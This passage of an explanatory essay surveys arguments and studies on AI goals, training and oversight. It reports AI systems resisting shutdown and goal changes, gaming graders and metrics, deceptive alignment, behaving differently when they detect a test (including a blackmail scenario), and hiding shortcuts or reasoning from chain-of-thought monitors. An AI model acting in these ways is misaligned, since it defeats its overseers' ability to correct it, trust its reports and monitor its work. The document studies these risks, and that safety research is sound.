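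A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job "and stop" would never create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan could still turn it into an agent. Other commenters asked where the line between tools and agents lies, and whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent. Armstrong thought the distinction was clear in extreme cases but muddled in between. He also said he had described a toy case, and that finding out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

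Even if Armstrong is right about which plan scores best, and therefore which one a good tool will recommend, the tool's owner still has to accept it, and Branwen explains why the owner will.

In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a powerful program that acts before anyone has the chance to refuse. The program first plans how to search for a solution, and that plan might start with getting more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. This is only possible if the program can act during the search. A route planner can't, but a model that can run code while it works on an answer sometimes could.

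### Why a robot might disable its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a chess robot that resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

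The sociopath is misleading, because the argument doesn't require any emotion. An article in Scientific American uses a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose that *p* is the chance that it succeeds if nobody interferes, and *q* is the chance that somebody switches it off first. Disabling the switch takes a little time and trouble, which lowers the chance of success by *c*. The robot's program compares two numbers:

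leave the switch alone: *p*(1 − *q*)

disable the switch: *p* − *c*

Disabling the switch gives the higher chance of success whenever *pq* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.02, then *pq* is 0.019, so disabling the switch is the better choice as long as doing so lowers the chance of success by less than about two percentage points. The program scores actions by how likely they are to produce coffee, and a robot that is off fetches none, so the calculation can favor disabling the switch without any fear of death.

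The same reasoning applies to resources such as money and computing power, and to the goal itself. If someone reprograms the robot to fetch tea, it will fetch less coffee, so preventing the change serves its current goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of very different agents to share instrumental goals. He thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an urge. People with all sorts of aims fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, he noted, but nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to do so. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and he thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

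The coffee calculation works only if the program can predict what happens when someone switches it off, can consider disabling the switch, and has a score that leaves out everything its owner would mind. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. This is right about the chess programs people use, which search only through legal moves and so can't consider protecting their power supply. But Omohundro had in mind a machine that reasons about the world around the board. An LLM agent with access to a computer's command line is much closer to that, because it can consider anything a person could do by typing.

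In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's thesis more formally. He imagined picking an agent's basic desires at random and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to favour. He found a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

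Drexler's services model suggests another reply, that a system with a bounded task doesn't need open-ended goals. For example, a robot that has to bring one cup of coffee by ten o'clock has little use for a power station. Bostrom answered a version of this argument by saying that an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. But he said that this happens only if the agent gives up nothing it values to get the extra resources. If the developer penalizes the agent for using time and electricity, another count soon stops being worthwhile.

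Bounds and costs therefore do a lot to limit how many resources a system seeks, but they do less to keep it from disabling its off switch. The robot had only a single errand, and disabling the switch was still the better option. Drexler's reply needs a further condition, that the system's score includes obeying whoever wants to stop it. Omohundro would agree that designers should try to add one. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems, but some people stood up and screamed at him instead.

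An agent that protects its goal is no more self-directed than the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would change its own goal, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, but even then it would make the change to serve its old goal.

### Persistence as a kind of wanting

Omohundro and Bostrom assume a system that already has a goal. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), tried to explain where the goal would come from. In 2023 some people observed that LLMs didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that LLMs were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

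He used "want" in what he called a behaviourist sense, meaning that a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way. Long projects run into surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would never finish. So any system that reliably finishes long projects will behave as though it wants something.

Soares added a second claim, for which he said he gave even less argument, that what an AI wants might not be what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends. Pursuing those things used to have roughly the same effect as trying to leave descendants, until birth control let people pursue them without having children.

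Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One online chapter, *The Road to Wanting*, treats wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F does something a little like wanting, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heating forever. The chapter's next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched. The wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it outside and go in to inspect. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result, though a wasp in another colony caught on after two or three. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that each improvement in learning, predicting and planning lets an animal overcome more kinds of obstacle, so evolution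 keeps producing creatures that act as if they want things. They expect training to make AI act this way too.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* is less definite about how hard a task has to be to require an agent. It allows that a system with good intuitions about drugs might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, but suggests that curing ageing would take a far more persistent and strategic system.

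Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that Soares had overstated the connection. A system that is good at working out which actions will achieve *X* may be just as helpful when asked about *Y*, so the user controls what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano saw a sleight of hand in moving from wants set by the prompt to wants of this kind. He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to have wants in the behavioural sense. He thought that a system that earns high reward in many settings would probably want reward, or something that usually goes with it, whether or not its tasks were long.

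A commenter defended Soares with a point Soares had made elsewhere, that nobody can write out the plan for a long project in advance. Even a chess program can't print all its moves before the game, because its opponent has too many possible replies. The plan has to include something that reasons about events as they happen, and people then have to worry about that reasoner's goals.

Another participant asked why one couldn't just request the next good action each time. In a six-month project, for example, a person could rate each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looks. Training on those ratings might produce a system that aims only to satisfy the rater for the next hour. The project could still succeed, much as a corporation can pursue a long-term goal that its individual parts don't share. This is the most direct answer to Soares, and it fits well with Drexler's bounded tasks. Nobody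 in the exchange knew how much performance would be lost this way, and a large loss would bring back the commercial pressure that Branwen described.

The participants also disagreed about what a tool is. One critic predicted that AI would soon write good novels, with foreshadowing, while staying about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another reader replied that the disagreement was mostly about the word "tool-like", which nobody had defined, and compared defining it to separating living from non-living things. A third proposed asking whether the system has preferences about the outside world that don't depend on what someone has asked it. A calculator has no such preferences, though an engineer can put one inside a machine that does. By this test, a model on its own might be a tool, while the same model in a scaffold, with instructions to reach Lisbon by Friday, is part of an agent. Barak's forklift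 can be understood in the same way.

Soares's definition, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. A travel assistant already "wants", in his sense, to get its user to Lisbon if it finds another airport when the cheap flight sells out. He said himself that his claim seemed almost tautological, and the closer it is to a tautology, the less we can learn from it about aims that nobody assigned. His argument about those aims therefore depends on his second claim, that training can instil a different target from the intended one. His analogy with evolution makes this plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

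Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such a machine to resemble us inside. They write that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, and that a machine can pursue objectives doggedly without anything like a human feeling of determination. They fear that training will leave AI with a tangle of strange, inhuman motives that happened to earn high scores. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that responds to their book, agrees that this concern is serious but finds it less worrying than they do. Even if Stross is right that nobody will soon build a human-like mind, that wouldn't count against any of these arguments, which are only about AI acting without approval and persisting towards a goal.

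## What is optimised when an AI system is trained, and by whom

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI with motives that nobody chose. Stross's phrase "self-optimizing tools" suggests that the AI adjusts itself. Working through a single training step with numbers helps in judging both claims.

### One weight

The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*. It multiplies its input *x* by *w* to make a prediction. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the model predicts 2, which is too low by 4. The training program squares this error to get a penalty of 16.

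The program then works out the gradient, which is how fast the penalty changes as the weight increases:

gradient = 2 × (*wx* − target) × *x* = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller penalty. The program therefore moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, by a small fraction of the gradient's size. With a fraction of 0.1:

new *w* = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

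The model now predicts 5.2, and the penalty has fallen from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes the weight to 2.92 and the penalty to about 0.03, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, the right value. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. To pre-train an LLM, they apply it to billions of weights at once, using a penalty for badly predicted tokens instead of the squared miss.

The model in this example only multiplies. A separate program computes the penalty and changes the weight. People wrote that program, supplied the example and chose the squared miss as the quantity to reduce. So "self-optimizing" is the wrong word for ordinary training, although Stross was right that people don't design the result, since nobody picked 2.6. This hardly matters with one weight, but with billions, people who know what they asked for often don't know how the network does it.

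### Learning from a reward

Gradient descent on examples requires a right answer to compare the model's output with. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to check whether the job got done, so it can be used for the many jobs where nobody can write out the right sequence of actions but a program can check the result.

Suppose that the travel assistant finds the cheap flight sold out. It can try another airport or report failure. The model computes a preference for each action, *a* for trying and *b* for reporting failure, and converts them into probabilities:

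probability of trying = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

Both preferences start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.50. On one attempt the assistant tries another airport and gets a ticket, and the scoring program gives it a reward of 1. In the plainest form of reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient update, the training program raises the preference for the action taken and lowers the other. With a step size of 1:

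new *a* = 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

new *b* = 0 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

With these preferences, the assistant has a probability of about 0.73 of trying another airport. A second success would raise that to about 0.82. If the assistant had reported failure and received no reward, the preferences would have stayed the same.

Only attempts that end in a ticket earn a reward, and the assistant gets a ticket more often when it retries, checks its work and recovers from errors. Over many attempts, training makes those habits more likely, even though nobody told the assistant to persist. This is one way a system can acquire what Soares called wanting in the behaviourist sense.

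The same update strengthens anything else that earns the reward. If the scoring program accepts a ticket for the wrong Friday, the assistant can learn to book the wrong Friday. The people who write the score can also introduce a subtler problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A developer who rewards completed bookings presumably wants satisfied travellers and values bookings as a means to that, but the score measures only bookings.

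### The score, the instruction and the learned goal

Three things could count as the goal of an AI assistant that books travel. One is the developer's training score, which counts completed bookings. Another is the traveller's instruction to reach Lisbon by Friday for under £300. The third is a target the model may have learned in training, such as reaching a payment page. When a cheap flight is available, booking it satisfies all three. When the only seat left costs £340, buying it would raise the score but break the instruction. What the assistant does then depends on what it learned.

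Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard account of how a score and a learned goal can differ. They began with the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. A training program fits this definition, and the network it produces may or may not fit it too.

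If the network does fit, its objective is whatever happened to work in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training does not favour either objective. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent might navigate skilfully to the furniture. Training is over by then, so the developer's score no longer affects what the agent does.

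In 2019 this was largely conjecture, because the planning networks they could cite had been designed to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a network that had learned to plan without such help. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity where it was going to push boxes later, and could see it drop a route that wouldn't work and form a longer one. When they altered the activity that encoded the plan, the network's moves changed to match. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone designing it to plan, but it doesn't show that the planner will have a goal its trainers didn't want. The network is tiny compared with an LLM,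 and its plans were for solving the puzzle, as its trainers intended.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputed the assumption that an agent trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens trash-related computations. The robot may later become clever enough to understand the button, but its training has not made it care about the button. Turner accepted that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, such as tidy floors.

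Hubinger's group and Turner agree that the score and the learned goal can differ. They disagree more about whether a model is likely to aim at the score. Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal works out what training rewards and does it to serve that goal. Turner expected capable agents to care about reward only weakly and secondarily. He said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

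An LLM is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and tests before it receives its first reward, so it can reason about the grader early on, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen had increased during some of the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models.

However, a model might write about graders without acting on what it writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. The researchers took snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed only at ability, with no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the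 task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
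|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend far more on what it thought the grader would reward. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The snapshot from late in training gave an even number.

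This result is serious evidence against reading Turner's essay as reassurance that developers needn't worry about models chasing the score, but it doesn't refute his main point. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, and their test can't distinguish the two. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The researchers doubt that such training would fully solve the problem, because a model that always correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same rewards as one that shares its developers' goals.

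### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs lack a goal. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called having a goal the essence of intelligence. When Patel suggested that an LLM's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." A model that predicts text does not influence the text that comes next, and nothing about predicting text makes one thing the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that earns reward.

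This description fits pre-training well. But developers now also put LLMs through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which provides the standard of right and wrong that Sutton asked for. Patel made this point using the example of a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that in mathematics such models "can have a goal to find the proof", and added that they are "in some way given that goal". He held that the physical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

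So the claim that LLMs have no goal is false of those trained with reinforcement learning, at least by Sutton's own standard. That standard may be too easy to meet, because if Turner is right, rewarding a system during training doesn't guarantee that it will have a matching goal afterwards. Even when trainers do give a system a goal, the system hasn't chosen it.

Another part of Sutton's objection has held up better. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about the company they founded, Sutton was less dismissive and put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He complained that they stop learning on release: "Their weights never change." *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the two processes. During training, a program improves the model. After release, the model can still look for good actions but nothing improves it, whereas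 people look for good actions and improve at the same time.

Developers freeze the weights partly because training on new examples can damage what a model has already learned. In the one-weight model, suppose that training has reached *w* = 3, so an input of 2 correctly gives 6. A user then supplies one new example, with an input of 1 and a right answer of 10. One step of gradient descent moves the weight to 4.4. The prediction for the new example improves from 3 to 4.4, but the prediction for the old one goes from 6 to 8.8, and its penalty rises from zero to 7.84. A large network has far more capacity to fit both examples, but learning one thing at a time still damages its earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks better algorithms can cure it, for instance by giving each weight its own step size so that most weights barely change.

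His complaint already has exceptions. Javed mentioned the code editor Cursor, whose autocomplete model is retrained in batches on data from many users, but the company still collects the data and runs the retraining.

### How a model becomes an agent

A model with frozen weights can still adjust to events because its input changes. In ReAct, a common design that Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, describe, the scaffold's loop alternates reasoning with action, so the model can revise its plan as results come in. An agent fixing a fault in a company's payroll software might go through these steps:

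1. **Observe.** The scaffold gives the model the task, a record of the work so far and the latest test result, which is that pay for 29 February comes out as zero.
2. **Reason.** The model writes that the date code probably ignores leap years.
3. **Act.** It writes a request to edit a particular file, and the scaffold makes the edit.
4. **Repeat.** The scaffold runs the tests again and adds the result to the record. If a different test now fails, the next round starts from that failure.

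The agent has more information in the fourth round than in the first only because the record is longer. If someone deletes the record, the agent has only the information it started with.

Developers can also run reinforcement learning on the whole loop. They let the model attempt thousands of such jobs, reward the attempts that pass the tests, and update the weights. Training then strengthens the model's habits of working through the loop as well as its habits of writing, so it is harder to attribute an agent's persistence to the scaffold alone.

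### AI that improves AI

Some agents do optimise parts of themselves. Fang and colleagues review systems that rewrite their own prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), reorganise their memories, build new tools or change how several agents divide the work. For example, a customer-service agent might mishandle refunds after a policy change. Another component proposes a new instruction to check the purchase date first, tries it on past cases and keeps it if the agent handles more of them correctly. This resembles training in that proposed changes are kept or rejected according to a score, but the changes are to text or software, and the model's weights can stay the same. In August 2025 they still described full self-evolution as "a long-term goal", and most agents they knew of kept the configuration people had given them.

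AI increasingly helps to build other AI, and now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In April 2026, Anthropic stated in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers.

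Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Their fuller write-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, explains the procedure. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, devised training methods and wrote the code. They trained a small open model for about half an hour at a time, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

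share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 per cent honest answers to 90 per cent has closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

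The agents' best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to larger models. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise around 150 methods, whereas the researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their performance. Originality may not have mattered much, as 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery used one published technique.

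In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model therefore did much of the work of training a stronger one, and the stronger one was the kind of system that companies sell.

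A good way to test claims of this sort is to ask, as Javed does, who would produce the training data if all the engineers went on vacation. In these experiments, the agents produced it. The engineers could have left for the 48 hours of a run, and even the monitor that checked the agents' code for cheating was a model. The agents were highly autonomous in their choice of methods, but they had no say over what counted as success. People chose the ten failures, picked or built the benchmarks, set the computing budget and forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model. People also decide which models to release.

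Setting the score gives people control only if they notice when an agent games it. Anthropic's monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and the company warns that future models may be harder to catch. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research group Arcadia Impact describes a run that a researcher who knew the task well judged reasonably successful. Only a later look at the logs revealed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even if the agents doing the research behind a safety assessment aren't trying to deceive anyone, people could end up believing that a dangerous system is safe.

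## Attempts to read the inside of AI models

An AI system's work would be easier to check if people could see why it did what it did. People can understand a system in one way and not in another, although Stross's phrase "defy human comprehension" implies that they can't see why it acts as it does. For example, the developers of a travel assistant know its training procedure exactly, because they wrote it. They may also be able to predict that it will book an acceptable flight about 95 times in 100, but they may still have no idea why it sent one traveller to Lisbon through Oslo.

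Knowing how a model was trained doesn't guarantee good predictions of its behaviour. In one experiment for Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers trained a model on data containing only wrong answers to maths problems, and it became flattering, malicious and prone to making up facts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had to test Gemini for cheating, needless refusals and unsafe answers to find out which stage of training had shaped these traits. The team was surprised to find that it was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example responses, as described in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*.

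### Finding a trait and changing it

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, the activations depend on the text. Researchers can record all of them, but they are hard to interpret because a concept such as flattery usually corresponds to an unlabelled pattern across many activations.

Anthropic found the pattern for flattery, among other traits, as follows:

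1. A program takes a written description of the trait and produces prompts that lead the model to flatter, along with others that lead it not to.
2. Researchers record the activations while the model writes both sets of answers.
3. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a persona vector.
4. They add this vector to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and see whether it flatters more.

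Suppose that a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 in flattering answers and 1 and 2 in the others. The persona vector would be (4, 0), because the second number doesn't change with flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same subtraction, and uses a multiplier, α, to set how strongly to steer the model:

new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

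If the old activations are (2, 3) and α is 0.5, the new ones are (4, 3). A negative α suppresses the trait.

In the fourth step, researchers added the pattern and the model started to flatter, which showed that the pattern can cause flattery as well as accompany it. Adding the vectors for malice and for making things up had the corresponding effects. Researchers could also use the vectors to predict these behaviors, because the vectors became active before the model began its answer. The vectors helped identify training data that would make a model worse. For instance, some conversations involving romantic role play activated the flattery vector, though a human reader or an LLM judge might not have seen a problem. Models trained on the data that activated this vector most strongly became the most flattering.

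Anthropic demonstrated all this on two small open models, with seven and eight billion weights. Subtracting a vector after training removed the unwanted trait but also made the model less capable, so the pattern probably affects more than the trait it is named after. Adding the vector *during* training worked better. Because the vector already supplied the flattery, training did not have to change the weights to produce it, and the researchers could remove the vector afterwards. But a persona vector doesn't explain how the network produces flattery, or why it flattered a particular user.

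### Words the model does not write

To explain a particular answer, researchers have to find the steps that led to it, which they have done for some simple tasks, such as addition. The method in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applies more broadly because researchers don't have to choose a trait beforehand. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active, including words the model never writes.

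Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude's internal pattern for "spider" became active partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also asked four questions about France and replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This is a real explanation of a particular answer, and it passes a demanding test because one alteration changed four different answers as the explanation predicts.

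Researchers still cannot read most of what happens inside the model. These word patterns make up less than a tenth of its internal activity, and only a few dozen are active at a time. When the researchers deleted them, Claude almost lost its ability to reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish. The method also detects only patterns tied to single vocabulary items, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express. Nobody yet knows how a concept enters the small set of active patterns.

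A different approach, in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is to train a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Nobody knows the right description, so the researchers need an indirect way to score one. They train one copy of the model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations:

original activations → written description → reconstructed activations

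The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the score. On a popular set of coding problems, the descriptions indicated 26 per cent of the time that Claude was treating the problem as a test, compared with less than 1 per cent of the time in conversations with real users.

The researchers also gave an automated investigator a model that they had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The investigator identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had other interpretability tools but no descriptions. That is a large improvement, but the investigator still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

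Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text the model had read. The score rewards text that helps the second copy rebuild the numbers, and a false statement might do that too. Each description also runs to hundreds of tokens, which takes too much computing for developers to use the method on everything a model does. The 26 per cent is therefore a rough figure. The contrast with ordinary conversations is stronger evidence, because if the suspicions were only errors in the descriptions, some should appear in those conversations too.

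In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive, internal patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything, and it never attempted blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers switched off those patterns and others like them, it sometimes attempted blackmail. If a model can tell a test from a real situation, its good behaviour in the test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

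### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Reading a model's chain of thought takes far less work than decoding its activations. Guan, Wang and colleagues say in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this method has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but they warn that changes in training or further increases in scale could undermine it. The method also works only if the text reflects what led to the answer.

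Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises and extends. A model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, B. Researchers then ask it the same question with a hint that the answer is C. If it now picks C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, in 39 per cent. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

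Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and found that it did in 70 per cent of these cases overall. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and a model's size had little to do with it. The type of hint made a large difference:

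| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 54% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 78% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

Models were thus more likely to mention a stolen answer key than a professor's opinion. This suggests that reading a model's reasoning is somewhat more useful for catching cheating than for telling whether the model is just agreeing with the user.

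These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 83 per cent overall instead of 70. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 99 and 68 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost double the earlier figure, and Young thinks more explicit hints, looser judging and updates to the model may explain the rise. No single number here reliably measures how honest a model's reasoning is, but both studies found many answers that changed because of something the reasoning left out.

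Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers. A rough keyword search found hints in about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 29 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Still, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than someone who can read the reasoning.

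The test may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy the letter C from a hint without intermediate steps, but a long task may be too hard to do without writing some steps down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* therefore examines how well a monitor can detect what an agent is doing from the available evidence. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent, and incomplete reasoning can still reveal a plan to cheat.

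### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers could try to make a model's reasoning look better by penalising bad thoughts. Google did this by accident, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts on its tasks also applied to its chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

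Over the course of training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If these measures pick out the same behaviour, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

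| | Mentioned in the reasoning | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| End of training | 80 | 46 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly.

The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. It is still persuasive, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. Google cites the accident as one example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

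A model's written reasoning can also become less informative if the model writes less of it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers believe that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning without visible text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In July 2025, he had been one of about forty researchers who asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model.

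### People and firms are opaque too

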